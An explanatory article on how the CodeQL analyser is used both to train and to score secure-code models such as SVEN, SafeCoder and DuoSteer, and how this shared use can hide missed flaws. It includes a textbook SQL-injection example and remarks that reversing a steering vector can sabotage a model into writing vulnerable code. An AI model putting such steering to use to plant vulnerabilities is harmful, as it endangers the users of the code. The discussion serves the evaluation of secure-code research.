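# Training and Testing Secure-Code Models with the Same Static Analyser

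## What is a static analyser, and how is it used to train and test secure-code models?

A static analyser is a program that looks for flaws in source code without running it. Software companies have long used static analysers to check their developers' code, and since 2021 researchers have also used them to check code written by language models. Code models learn from public code and reproduce some of its vulnerabilities. To reduce these, several research groups have trained a short prefix that shifts the model's output, fine-tuned the model on secure and insecure examples, or altered its internal activations while it generates code. The model without these changes is the base model, and the model with them is the hardened model.

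Most researchers judge whether the treatment worked by counting alerts from one analyser, CodeQL, which GitHub maintains. Some also use CodeQL in the treatment itself. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used CodeQL to sort them into safe and vulnerable groups. They used the two groups to compute a direction in the model's activations that points towards the safe group, and added that direction while the model wrote new programs. CodeQL raised fewer alerts on these new programs.

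The steered model may write safer code, or it may just write code in which CodeQL finds no vulnerabilities. These are equivalent only to the extent that CodeQL detects the vulnerabilities present. In *Position*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether reported gains reflect reasoning about security or pattern matching that masks vulnerabilities. Their short position paper does not settle the question. The answer depends largely on what an analyser does with a program.

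### From source code to alert

Analysers need a shared vocabulary for flaws, and they usually use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list of software weakness types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. SQL injection, for example, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, is CWE-89. The list is a tree, with abstract entries at the top and specific ones below, and a single mistake can fall under several numbers. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) find at least five CWE entries that fit a short C program, which reads the number of items in a shopping list from the user and allocates memory for them without checking that number.

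Take a function for a web page that looks up a user by name, adapted from an example in GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*:

```python
def show_user(request):
    name = request.GET["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % name
    cursor.execute(query)
```

If a visitor enters `alice`, the database returns Alice's record. But entering `' OR '1'='1` ends the quoted string early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user.

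GitHub's *About CodeQL* describes three steps in a CodeQL analysis. The first turns the code into a database. An extractor reads Python source files directly, but for a compiled language it monitors the compiler as it runs. The database contains tables of the program's expressions and statements, its syntax tree, and a data-flow graph, which shows how values can move through the program.

In the second step, CodeQL runs queries against this database. A query is a small program that describes a pattern. The relevant one here, `py/sql-injection`, is tagged CWE-89. It looks for a path in the data-flow graph from a source, where untrusted data enters (`request.GET`), to a sink, where that data could do damage (the SQL text that `cursor.execute` receives). The visitor's name doesn't reach the sink unchanged, because the third line builds a new string from it. CodeQL therefore uses taint tracking,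 which marks data from a source, and anything derived from it, as tainted.

GitHub's *Using flow state for precise data flow analysis* explains that a path counts only if it avoids every sanitiser, a step that makes the data harmless for the attack in question. Nothing in `show_user` sanitises the name, so the path counts, and in the last step CodeQL turns it into an alert that lists the locations along the path.

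GitHub recommends writing `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", [name])` instead. This passes the name as a separate argument, so the database library handles the quoting and no tainted data enters the SQL text. The edit removes both the alert and the flaw, so a model that learns to make it has learned something about security, however it was trained.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

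A false negative is a vulnerable program that the analyser fails to flag, and a false positive is a safe program that it flags. Small changes to `show_user` produce both.

If the name comes from the command line instead of a web request, the query is just as open to injection. But according to GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for Python*, CodeQL by default treats only data from the network as untrusted. Files, command-line arguments, environment variables and standard input count as sources only if the person running the analysis enables them. Without a source, CodeQL finds no path and raises no alert. This default is sensible for a script that only its owner runs, but it is less suited to benchmarks for code models, whose tasks are often bare functions with no web framework around them.

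Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, show such a function, which takes the name of a backup script and runs it with `bash`. They count this as command injection (CWE-78), but CodeQL raised no alert with either its default or extended rules for that weakness, likely because it does not treat a plain function parameter as a source of untrusted input. The label is also debatable, since the task was to run whatever script the caller supplied.

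The sink can also be missing. Suppose the last line passes the query to `pandas.read_sql_query`, a data-analysis library function that sends SQL to a database much as `cursor.execute` does. CodeQL cannot trace data through library functions whose source code it does not have, according to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, so people have to write models of how those functions behave. For years, CodeQL had no SQL injection model for pandas.

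In the GitHub issue *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user posted a query-building function that Bandit, another analyser for Python, had flagged and CodeQL had not. A maintainer replied that the function only built and returned a string, and that nothing in it showed the string reaching a database or an outsider controlling its contents. After the user sent more detail, the maintainer added that CodeQL had no model of pandas data tables, which was at least one reason it hadn't flagged the code. Nobody in the exchange established whether an attacker could have exploited the code.

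GitHub filled this gap in a later release by adding SQL injection models for pandas. CodeQL likewise treated other database libraries, such as `pyodbc` and `oracledb`, as sinks only after GitHub added models for them. One version of CodeQL can therefore pass a generated program as secure when the next version flags the same program as vulnerable.

The pandas repair also shows how a cautious rule can create false positives. *Python: Add Pandas SQLi sinks* (sylwia-budzynska, 2025) proposed treating every call to `pandas.read_sql` as a sink. That function accepts either an SQL query or a table name, and calls with a table name are not open to injection. An automated review comment warned that the rule might flag these safe calls too.

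Home-made sanitisers cause the same problem. If `show_user` first called `is_plain_name` and continued only when the name consisted of letters and digits, the injection would fail, but CodeQL has no general way to determine that a "true" result means the name is safe. Before April 2026, developers had to write custom CodeQL code to make it recognise their own checks. A short configuration file is now enough, as GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) describes. A researcher who scores thousands of generated programs, each with its own helper functions, is unlikely to write either.

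Bandit's rule for SQL injection, *B608*, instead flags strings that look like SQL queries assembled from parts. It reports them with low confidence, or with medium confidence if the string is passed to a call such as `execute`. The rule needs no source and no path, so it can catch the pandas case without any pandas-specific rules. As the CodeQL maintainer guessed in the issue, this approach probably produces more false positives.

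Recall is the share of truly vulnerable programs that an analyser flags, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Computing it requires knowing by other means which programs are vulnerable. A blind spot is a kind of flaw that the analyser does not flag, such as the one in the command-line version of `show_user` under CodeQL's default settings. Recall is an average over the programs in the test, whereas a blind spot is systematic, so analysing more samples will not reveal it. The difference matters in practice because CodeQL misses many flaws in generated code.

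### The security ratio

Studies of hardened models usually condense the alerts into a security ratio. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, define it as follows:

security ratio = secure completions ÷ (all completions − duplicates − completions that do not compile)

"Secure" here means that CodeQL raised no alert. Yan and Yao instead report the share of programs that CodeQL flags. Because static analysis misses an unknown number of flaws, they advise reading their figure as a rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

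Counting only distinct programs in the denominator can also distort the ratio. Suppose a model answers one prompt 25 times, and 20 of the answers are the same vulnerable program while the other five are safe and all different. Removing the 19 duplicates leaves six programs, five of them safe, so the ratio is 83 per cent, even though a user would have received vulnerable code four times out of five.

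Code that does not compile can also raise a model's ratio, because only valid programs are counted. If a base model writes 25 valid programs and CodeQL flags ten, the ratio is 60 per cent. If the hardened version writes ten programs that do not compile, and CodeQL flags three of the other 15, the ratio rises to 80 per cent, although the number of valid programs without an alert has fallen from 15 to 12. The ratio also involves no test of function, so a program that compiles but does nothing useful counts as much as one that works.

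### How CodeQL became the yardstick

The practice goes back to a study by Pearce and colleagues, who examined GitHub's coding assistant Copilot in the summer of 2021, shortly after its release. For each of 18 CWEs, they wrote three short unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce the weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. After they removed duplicates and programs that did not compile, 1,084 programs remained, of which 477 (44 per cent) were vulnerable. They chose the analyser CodeQL because it could scan for a wider range of weaknesses than other tools, and they remarked that it seemed fair to test one GitHub product with another.

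Their marking rules were deliberately lenient. They checked each program only for the CWE that its scenario was about. If Copilot built a dangerous SQL string but stopped before using it, they marked the program as not vulnerable. They also assumed that calls to undefined functions were safe. They did not test whether the code worked as intended.

This was the careful choice for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether Copilot often writes vulnerable code, and each flaw they missed weakened the evidence for their conclusion that it does. In a study of a hardened model, the same leniency can make the model look more secure than it is, because each flaw the analyser misses in its output counts as a success.

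In that first study, Pearce and colleagues also took 28 of the 54 scenarios from CodeQL's own examples and documentation. They considered this the best source because such scenarios were ready for evaluation with the tool. CodeQL could not assess the weakness in 14 of the 54 scenarios, so they inspected those programs by hand.

Later work kept the automatic part. Dai and colleagues found that research on secure code generation mostly relies on CodeQL alone, which they trace to earlier evaluation practice. Sun and colleagues still draw 25 completions per prompt, filter out duplicates and broken code, and run CodeQL on the rest. Yan and Yao picked five CWEs for which validated CodeQL queries exist. Their scoring is therefore reliable within its limits, but the test leaves out weaknesses that CodeQL cannot judge.

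### Where the analyser enters

Scoring is one of four points at which an analyser can be used in training and testing a hardened model. The earliest is labelling the training data. When researchers sort examples with CodeQL, its errors become wrong labels. For example, before CodeQL added support for pandas, it would have labelled a vulnerable `show_user` that used `pandas.read_sql_query` as safe, and the model would have learned from it as a safe example.

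Researchers can also save several versions of a model during training, or try several strengths of an intervention, and use the analyser to pick the one whose code triggers the fewest alerts. The analyser labels no training data in this case, but its results, including its errors, partly determine which candidate is kept. PromSec, one of the methods that Dai and colleagues examined, applies this kind of selection to each program. It repeatedly revises the code and the prompt until an external scanner such as Bandit finds no more problems.

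A held-out analyser is one that researchers use only to score the model after training. It makes mistakes like any other analyser, but the model has had no chance to adapt to them. A shared analyser is one that they use both to build or select the model and to score it.

Finally, a development pipeline can run CodeQL at deployment and block code that raises an alert. GitHub began filtering insecure patterns out of Copilot's suggestions in February 2023. *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), which introduced the trained security prefix SVEN, argues that such a filter and a hardened model complement each other, because the prefix changes what the model generates and the filter probably acts on the finished code. How much the filter adds depends on whether it catches flaws that the hardened model still produces.

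### Degrees of dependence

Training and testing are least independent when both use the same rules. Yan and Yao used CodeQL both to label the training examples and to check the model's output for the same five CWEs. If CodeQL's query for one of these CWEs misses certain flaws, code containing them is counted as safe in both the training data and the final results.

Training and testing can also use the same tool with different rules. Sun and colleagues hardened their models on nine CWEs, using existing pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, and tested them on those nine and 17 others. The two groups correspond to 17 and 24 CodeQL rules, with no overlap. This is a good test of whether a model has learned more than a handful of patterns, but the two sets of rules can still share blind spots. According to GitHub's documentation, a sink typically matters to one or two queries, whereas most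 taint-tracking queries use the same sources. A missing source therefore affects many more queries than a missing sink does. With default settings, for example, the queries for SQL and shell commands both miss a name that arrives on the command line.

Two studies that both scored their models with CodeQL may have applied quite different tests, because CodeQL has several suites of queries. GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python* lists a default suite, an extended suite with extra security queries of slightly lower precision, and a third suite that adds checks for maintainability and reliability. In version 2.22.1, by GitHub's count, the default suite contained 476 security queries across all languages and covered 166 CWEs. The extended suite added 129 queries and 32 CWEs.

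Training and testing are least dependent on each other when they share only the list of CWEs, as when people label the training examples for CWE-89 by hand and an analyser then checks the output for CWE-89. The labels do not inherit the analyser's errors, although both training and testing miss any weakness outside the list. Adding a second analyser at the scoring stage reduces the dependence further. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) scores its steered models with both CodeQL and Sonar. Two analysers can disagree about the same CWE. Bandit's rule and CodeQL's query are both labelled CWE-89, but only one of them flagged the function in the pandas issue.

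## How do prefix tuning and security instruction tuning use the analyser?

*Large Language Models for Code* (Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, and *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group at ETH Zurich, introduced SafeCoder. Both methods learn from pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and the researchers scored both hardened models with CodeQL. For SVEN, people read the repairs and selected the genuine ones, whereas for most of SafeCoder's new data, the researchers used CodeQL to select them.

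### SVEN's prefix

SVEN leaves the base model's weights unchanged. A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it uses hidden states, the internal vectors it has computed for all the earlier tokens. SVEN adds a short sequence of extra vectors, called a prefix, before the first token of the prompt, and these influence every later step. The vectors have the same shape as ordinary hidden states but need not correspond to any words, because training sets their values directly. They add about 0.1 per cent to the model's parameters, and training them took less than three hours even for the largest models in the study.

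SVEN trains two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. To harden a model, a user keeps only the secure prefix. A written instruction could not replace the prefix, at least for the models of that time. When He and Vechev put the comment "The following code is secure" in front of the prompt, CodeGen-2.7B's security ratio did not improve.

One training pair consists of two versions of a Python function that returns text for a web page. The vulnerable version contains the line `content = await self.content`, which lets a malicious user's script reach the page. The repaired version has `content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`, which makes the script harmless. The rest of the function is the same in both versions and is unrelated to the flaw.

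SVEN therefore uses a mask that assigns 1 to each token in the changed code and 0 to every other token. In repaired functions, the mask covers only the changed characters. In vulnerable functions, it covers the whole changed line, because a repair that only adds characters, like this one, would otherwise leave nothing to mark. In He and Vechev's tests, this mixed scheme worked better than masking by line only, masking by character only, or not distinguishing changed code at all.

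### The three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Let c be the property of a training program (secure or vulnerable), and let m_t be the mask value of its token x_t. Write p_c for the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token with the matching prefix in place, p_opp for those with the opposite prefix, and p_base for those with no prefix. SVEN's losses are then:

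```text
L_LM = − Σ m_t · log p_c(x_t)

L_CT = − Σ m_t · log [ p_c(x_t) / (p_c(x_t) + p_opp(x_t)) ]

L_KL =   Σ (1 − m_t) · KL(p_c ‖ p_base)

L    = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL
```

The language-modelling loss, L_LM, makes the changed tokens more likely under the matching prefix. In the example, it trains the secure prefix to produce `markupsafe.escape` and the vulnerable prefix to produce the line without it.

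The contrastive loss, L_CT, trains the two prefixes to give the same token different probabilities. Suppose the secure prefix gives `escape` a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.2. The fraction in the formula is 0.75, and the loss for this token is about 0.29. If both prefixes gave it 0.6, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. But probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 also give 0.75, so a model could have a low contrastive loss while hardly ever writing the sanitiser. SVEN therefore also needs L_LM, which depends on the probability itself.

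L_KL applies to the unchanged tokens. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. This loss keeps the prefix from altering the base model's behaviour on code unrelated to the flaw.

These formulas don't include an analyser, so CodeQL could influence SVEN's training only through the choice of training pairs or settings such as the weights w_CT and w_KL.

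### CodeQL's part in SVEN

Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev started from three public datasets of vulnerability fixes. CrossVul and Big-Vul draw on the public register of known vulnerabilities (CVE), while VUDENC comes from a keyword search of GitHub commits, the recorded changes to a project's code. VUDENC includes a commit labelled as a path traversal fix because its message contained words like "path" and "fix", although it only changed a directory name. Other commits mixed a real fix with unrelated tidying, or used a function that exists in only one project.

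The two researchers inspected the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs in Python and C or C++, covering nine CWEs. They also trained a model on all 15,207 pairs from the same commits without this inspection. That model did worse on both security and functional tests, despite being trained on about 19 times as much data.

CodeQL therefore did not label SVEN's data, but it had some influence on which weaknesses the data covers. He and Vechev chose CWEs from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous for which they could find more than 40 fixes and automate the security evaluation. Requiring automated evaluation excludes weaknesses that CodeQL cannot judge, but it does not introduce CodeQL's errors into the labels.

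The researchers also used CodeQL to help choose the settings. They reserved six coding scenarios for development and reported results on 18 others. They justify the two loss weights with curves of the CodeQL-measured security ratio and functional test results. Raising w_CT to 4 improved security, but higher values damaged the code's function. They set w_KL to 1.6 for CodeGen-2.7B because higher values protected function but weakened the security effect. Because they had only two weights to set and functional tests limited the choice, they had little room to fit the model to CodeQL's errors.

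In the public code for *Large Language Models for Code*, the command for the functional test loads the last checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from the training run. This suggests, but does not prove, that CodeQL was not used to choose among checkpoints, which would have given it more influence.

He and Vechev used CodeQL mainly for scoring. They computed the security ratio much as Pearce and colleagues had scored Copilot, sampling 25 completions for each of the 18 scenarios, and repeated this ten times with different random seeds. CodeGen-2.7B's average security ratio rose from 59.1 per cent to 92.3 per cent with the secure prefix and fell to 36.8 per cent with the vulnerable one. These figures cover nine CWEs, with two scenarios each.

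The scenarios behind the average also had quite different outcomes. The ratio reached or came close to 100 per cent in both SQL injection scenarios, but fell by 11.3 points in a scenario about using memory after freeing it. The gain was smaller on CWEs outside the training data. The ratio rose from 53.4 to 77.1 per cent on four CWEs from the Copilot study by Pearce and colleagues, and from 49.1 to 57.3 per cent on 13 others.

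He and Vechev found a false negative and a false positive in CodeQL's official queries and reported both to its developers, who confirmed them. The developers fixed the false negative, and He and Vechev added their own correction for the false positive. They left out scenarios that need manual inspection because they considered it costly and subjective, so the reported ratio involved no human judgement.

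He and Vechev tested separately whether the generated code worked, using HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems with unit tests. CodeGen-2.7B's first-attempt success rate fell from 14.0 to 11.7 per cent. They consider this a slight reduction, though it is about a sixth of the base model's score. Because HumanEval uses different problems from the security scenarios, the result does not show how many of the programs counted in the 92.3 per cent worked.

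### SafeCoder's mixed training

SVEN was built for models that complete unfinished code, whereas SafeCoder is for models that follow instructions. SafeCoder works during instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example requests and good answers. Unlike SVEN, it changes the model itself. He et al. updated all the weights of the smaller models and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, for those with seven billion parameters.

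SafeCoder trains on a mix of ordinary and security examples. An ordinary example pairs an instruction with a desired answer. For the ordinary examples, SafeCoder uses 33,000 coding examples for the code models and 18,000 conversations with commercial chatbots for the general-purpose models. A security example pairs an instruction with two answers that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. In the SafeCoder paper's example, the instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure answer sets the key length to 2,048 bits and the vulnerable one to 1,024.

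As in SVEN, masks pick out the tokens on which the two answers differ, here just the number. With p for the probability that the model assigns to a token, given the instruction and the code so far, the losses are:

```text
ordinary example:   L_std = − Σ log p(o_t)

secure answer:      L_sec = − Σ m_t · log p(o_t)

vulnerable answer:  L_vul = − Σ m_t · log(1 − p(o_t))
```

L_std and L_sec are likelihood losses, which fall as the model becomes more likely to write the given answer. L_vul is an unlikelihood loss, which rises instead. For example, L_vul for the token `1024` is about 2.3 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 0.1 once training brings that probability down to 0.1.

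At each step, SafeCoder draws an example from the combined data. It applies L_std to an ordinary example and the sum of L_sec and L_vul to a security example. SafeCoder has no KL term because the ordinary examples keep the model useful. When He and colleagues used SVEN and SafeCoder to train StarCoder-1B and Phi-2 on the same data, the SVEN models lost functional correctness as they became more secure, while the SafeCoder models did well on both.

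### CodeQL as a filter for fixes

Inspecting commits by hand had limited SVEN to nine CWEs and two language families. In the SVEN paper, He and Vechev had suggested using an analyser such as CodeQL to find more fixes, and SafeCoder does this.

He and colleagues started with 145 million GitHub commits. They first ran a quick filter that searched the commit messages for keywords linked to particular CWEs and dropped commits that changed more than 40 lines or more than two files. About 150,000 commits remained. They then ran CodeQL on each project as it stood before and after the commit. This succeeded for about 25,000 commits and failed for the rest, typically because of missing library dependencies.

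A commit counted as a fix if CodeQL raised at least one alert of a given type before it and none after it. Only 1,211 commits passed, or 4.9 per cent of those CodeQL could analyse. For each pair, GPT-4 then wrote an instruction that described what the code does without mentioning security.

This rule checks that an alert disappeared, which usually, but not always, means the flaw is gone. If a developer had moved the query in `show_user` to pandas before CodeQL had rules for that library, the alert would have disappeared but the injection flaw would have remained, and the pipeline could have stored the new version as secure.

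Missing examples are probably the more common problem. The rule excludes any vulnerable function whose flaw CodeQL does not detect. For example, a real repair of an injection in pandas code would have failed the test, because CodeQL raised no alert on the vulnerable version. The reported counts do not show how many genuine fixes the rule discarded, since many of the rejected commits were presumably not security fixes.

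Later edits and hand-checked data from SVEN limit CodeQL's influence on the training data. He et al. removed a few pairs on which they thought CodeQL was wrong, reduced the number of examples of over-represented weaknesses, and added ten examples of null pointer errors. This left 465 pairs covering 23 CWEs and six languages. They then added SVEN's 803 pairs, so roughly 37 per cent of the 1,268 security examples came through the new collection process, and people labelled the rest.

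The researchers also used CodeQL to help set one training parameter. Some combinations of CWE and language had only a few examples, so SafeCoder repeats these until each combination has at least k. To choose k, the researchers trained StarCoder-1B five times at each of several values and ran their CodeQL-based security evaluation on the trained models. The security ratio rose with k up to about 20 and barely changed after that. They used 20 for code models and 40 for general-purpose ones. Because the ratio had levelled off by 20, the choice of k probably did little to fit the model to CodeQL.

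### SafeCoder's scores

For the final test, He and colleagues used 60 scenarios, with 100 programs for each. They took 18 from SVEN and adapted the other 42 from examples in CodeQL's own repository. They describe these as sufficiently different from the training data. They again used CodeQL to determine which programs counted as secure.

The right comparison for SafeCoder is a model with the same ordinary instruction tuning but no security examples, because ordinary tuning already raises the ratio a little. StarCoder-1B scored 55.6 per cent before any instruction tuning, 62.9 per cent after ordinary tuning and 92.1 per cent with SafeCoder. All six models scored between 89 and 93 per cent with SafeCoder. HumanEval scores fell slightly, by 1.0 point for StarCoder-1B and 2.7 for StarCoder-3B.

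He and colleagues also trained models on SVEN's pairs alone, without the newly collected ones. StarCoder-1B then reached 74.1 per cent, compared with 92.1 with all the data, and Phi-2 reached 69.2, compared with 90.9. A large part of the gain therefore depends on the pairs that CodeQL selected. The shared analyser may not be the reason, because the new pairs also added CWEs and languages that SVEN's data lacks, and the researchers wrote at least one test scenario for each combination of CWE and language in the new data. The experiment cannot separate the effect of more relevant examples from that of examples that suit CodeQL.

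On 15 scenarios for CWEs outside the training data, SafeCoder made little difference to three of the four models tested. CodeLlama-7B went from 49.3 to 50.4 per cent, Phi-2 from 63.3 to 62.8, and StarCoder-1B from 61.4 to 57.4. Only Mistral-7B improved clearly, from 57.7 to 67.4 per cent. If SafeCoder had taught the models a general ability to write code that CodeQL doesn't flag, these percentages should have risen here too. It seems instead to have taught them particular repairs. This test cannot show whether those repairs are real or only satisfy the matching CodeQL query.

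### Later fine-tuning work

The models behind these scores are small by current standards, and CodeGen-2.7B was weak at programming even then. Even so, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) still cites SVEN's rise from 59 to 92 per cent, and adds a warning from later research that prefix tuning may make the code less functional.

Newer methods have mostly tried to improve the training data. *Secure-Instruct* criticises approaches like SafeCoder for their limited and unbalanced datasets, and replaces commits from GitHub with synthetic pairs of vulnerable and secure code. ProSec also generates synthetic examples of common weaknesses. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProSec improved on datasets such as SafeCoder's by up to 25.2 per cent.

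Their own study, from May 2026, compares fine-tuning with three ways of prompting. They took ten unfinished Python web programs from earlier work on Copilot, each built around one CWE, and rewrote them in JavaScript, Java and Go. They wrote several secure completions of these programs by hand and used CodeQL to verify that they had no known weaknesses. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on the completions. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5, so they tested it with prompts only.

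This training data depends less on CodeQL than SafeCoder's pipeline does, because a person had already written each example to be secure. A flaw could enter the training set only if both the writer and CodeQL missed it.

The researchers then asked each model for ten completions per program and language, and scored the completions with CodeQL. Fine-tuning reduced the number of completions with at least one weakness by 63 to 68 per cent, depending on the model. They also report that total severity, the sum of the danger scores for every weakness found, fell by 76 to 83 per cent. The danger scores also come from CodeQL.

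The test used the same ten programs whose secure answers were in the training data. This is a more serious weakness than the shared analyser, because a model that had memorised the answers would do well under any analyser that accepts them. SVEN and SafeCoder avoided this by taking training and test code from different sources.

Much of the improvement in Python was available through prompting, without any training. In what the study calls meta prompting, the model first writes its own instructions for secure coding and then follows them, so it sees no examples that CodeQL has checked. Across the four models that were also fine-tuned, this reduced the number of flawed Python completions by an average of 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for fine-tuning. The gap was wider in Java, where meta prompting achieved a reduction of about 20 per cent and fine-tuning about 41 per cent.

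### Reasons and safeguards

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues prefer static analysis to running the code for three reasons. It is efficient, because nobody has to set up a database or supply user input. It covers every branch of a program, including those that a test might never reach. It is also reproducible, whereas results from running code can vary with the environment. They chose CodeQL because it finds vulnerabilities directly from source code and supports several languages. These are sensible reasons for scoring with a static analyser, but they would apply just as well to an analyser that had not checked the training data.

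The researchers found that CodeQL missed some weaknesses in Go, so they wrote a script that searches Go code for text patterns typical of path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe deserialisation (turning stored data back into program objects without checking it). They mention this script only for scoring. If they did not also use it to check the training samples, it is a small held-out analyser for these three kinds of flaw. With the script included, fine-tuning still reduced the number of flawed Go completions by 87 per cent, the largest reduction in any of the four languages.

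The first author also read all the code to look for false positives and missed weaknesses. The paper describes this reading for the models' original output, but mentions only CodeQL and the script for the prompted and fine-tuned output. If he did not read the later output, the comparison is uneven. Any missed flaws he added to the original results would make the later improvement look larger, and any false alarms he removed would make it look smaller.

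Two programs printed in the paper show that these checks could miss errors in both directions. One is a Go function for uploading PDF files, from the scenario about dangerous file types. It saves whatever the user sends without checking that the file is a PDF. The researchers recorded path traversal for this program, but not the dangerous upload the scenario was about. They detected no dangerous uploads in any of the original output for this scenario.

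The other is a Java program that deletes an email address from a database. It passes the address to the database as a separate argument, as in GitHub's repair for `show_user`. The study marks that line as improper input validation (CWE-20) because untrusted data reaches an external library. The line is not open to injection, though one can argue that the program should check the address first. CWE-20 was the most common weakness in the Java and JavaScript output, so alerts like this one may have made both the original and the hardened models look less secure than they were.

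### The argument from consistency

One reasonable argument for using the same analyser in training and testing is that "secure" then means the same thing at both stages. Suppose people label the training data and accept `is_plain_name`, the home-made check that lets only letters and digits through, as a repair for `show_user`. A model that learns this repair writes safe code, but CodeQL flags it, which lowers the model's score only because the labellers and the analyser disagree. If CodeQL also filters the training data, the model learns repairs that CodeQL recognises. This is useful to a company whose pipeline blocks code on CodeQL alerts, even when the home-made check would have been just as safe.

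Using CodeQL in both training and testing makes the score easier to interpret as a measure of how well the model learned what its trainers meant to teach, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of security, because CodeQL misses the same flaws in both.

A fair comparison between the base model and the hardened model also requires scoring both with the same tool, but that tool need not be the analyser used in training. Using one tool for both cancels out its errors only if it misses the same share of flaws in each model's programs. Training on data that CodeQL has filtered could change the share that CodeQL misses.

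SVEN, SafeCoder and the 2026 study all used CodeQL for scoring, but they relied on it to different degrees before that point:

| Method | Data source | Selection of settings | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 803 pairs from public datasets, chosen by hand | Loss weights justified with CodeQL scores and functional tests | CodeQL on 18 scenarios |
| SafeCoder | SVEN's 803 pairs plus 465 new ones, nearly all filtered by CodeQL | Minimum number of examples per class chosen with CodeQL scores | CodeQL on 60 scenarios |
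| Fine-tuning by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | Secure completions written by hand and checked with CodeQL | Training length adjusted to be comparable across platforms | CodeQL and a script for Go, on the ten programs also used in training |

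## How does activation steering use the analyser?

Activation steering doesn't need the training run that SVEN and SafeCoder require. Researchers feed secure and vulnerable programs to an unchanged model and record its activations (the vectors it computes for each token). They subtract the average activation for the vulnerable programs from the average for the secure ones, then add the resulting steering vector to the model's activations while it writes new code. The vector therefore depends heavily on who or what labelled the programs as secure or vulnerable.

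Yan and Yao's DuoSteer used CodeQL both to sort its examples and to score the results. Two other steering methods from 2026, SCS-Code and CrypSteer, took their examples from other sources.

### Subtracting two averages

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer updates the token's vector. Write a(x) for the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads program x. The basic recipe is then:

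```text
v = average of a(x) over secure programs
    − average of a(x) over vulnerable programs

during generation:   a ← a + α · v
```

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A negative α pushes the model towards vulnerable code, so anyone who can harden a model this way can also sabotage it.

This example uses activations of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). Suppose two secure versions of `show_user` produce the activations (4, 1) and (4, 2). Two vulnerable versions produce (1, 2) and (1, 6), and the one that produces (1, 6) sends its query to the database through pandas. The secure average is (4, 1.5) and the vulnerable average is (1, 4). Subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, −2.5). With α = 0.4, steering moves an activation of (2, 3) to (3.2, 2).

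If an analyser without rules for pandas sorts the same four programs, it puts the pandas version among the secure ones. The averages become (3, 3) and (1, 2), so v = (2, 1), and steering moves (2, 3) to (2.8, 3.4). The first number still rises, but by less, so the model moves less far towards the real repair. The second number now rises instead of falling, which moves the model towards the pandas version. If the model then writes more pandas code, the same analyser will raise fewer alerts.

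These numbers are invented. A real vector averages over hundreds or thousands of programs, so one wrong label has little effect. Random errors mostly shrink the vector, but if the analyser always misses the same kind of flaw, its errors shift the vector in a consistent direction.

### CodeQL's part in DuoSteer

DuoSteer has a separate safety vector for each of five CWEs. Yan and Yao took Python tasks from four existing collections and paired an answer that CodeQL had flagged with an unflagged answer to the same prompt. Because both answers share a prompt, the wording of the task cancels out in the subtraction. This produced 4,260 pairs, ranging from 393 for improper certificate validation (CWE-295) to 1,723 for cross-site scripting (CWE-79). Another 5,082 pairs matched an unflagged answer with a flagged one from a prompt that had asked for a vulnerability. Yan and Yao used these to help locate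 the parts of the model to steer, but not to compute the vectors.

Those parts are attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. For each head, Yan and Yao trained a simple classifier to predict CodeQL's label from the head's output, and kept the 256 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They then switched these heads off one at a time and measured how the model's preference between the two programs in a pair changed:

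```text
margin = log-likelihood per token of the unflagged program
         − log-likelihood per token of the flagged program

effect of a head = margin without the head − margin with it
```

If the margin falls from 0.10 to 0.04 when a head is turned off, the effect is −0.06, and the head normally pushes the model towards the unflagged program. DuoSteer ranks heads by this effect, and its ranking had almost no correlation with the classifiers' ranking (at most 0.072 in either direction). In both rankings, however, "secure" means that CodeQL raised no alert.

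Steering for safety alone often broke the code. On code injection (CWE-94), the share of programs that worked fell from 25.5 to 9.8 per cent. Yan and Yao therefore added a vector for correctness. They generated programs with safety steering, kept those that CodeQL did not flag, and had GPT-4.1 judge which of them did what the task required. They derived the correctness vector from roughly 400 pairs of working and failing programs per CWE. The filter removes security differences that CodeQL can detect from this comparison, but a working program with a flaw that CodeQL misses still serves as a good example.

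During generation, DuoSteer adds both vectors, each at its own set of heads:

```text
z ← z + α_s · v_safe / σ         (at heads chosen for safety)
      + α_c · v_correct / σ      (at heads chosen for correctness)
```

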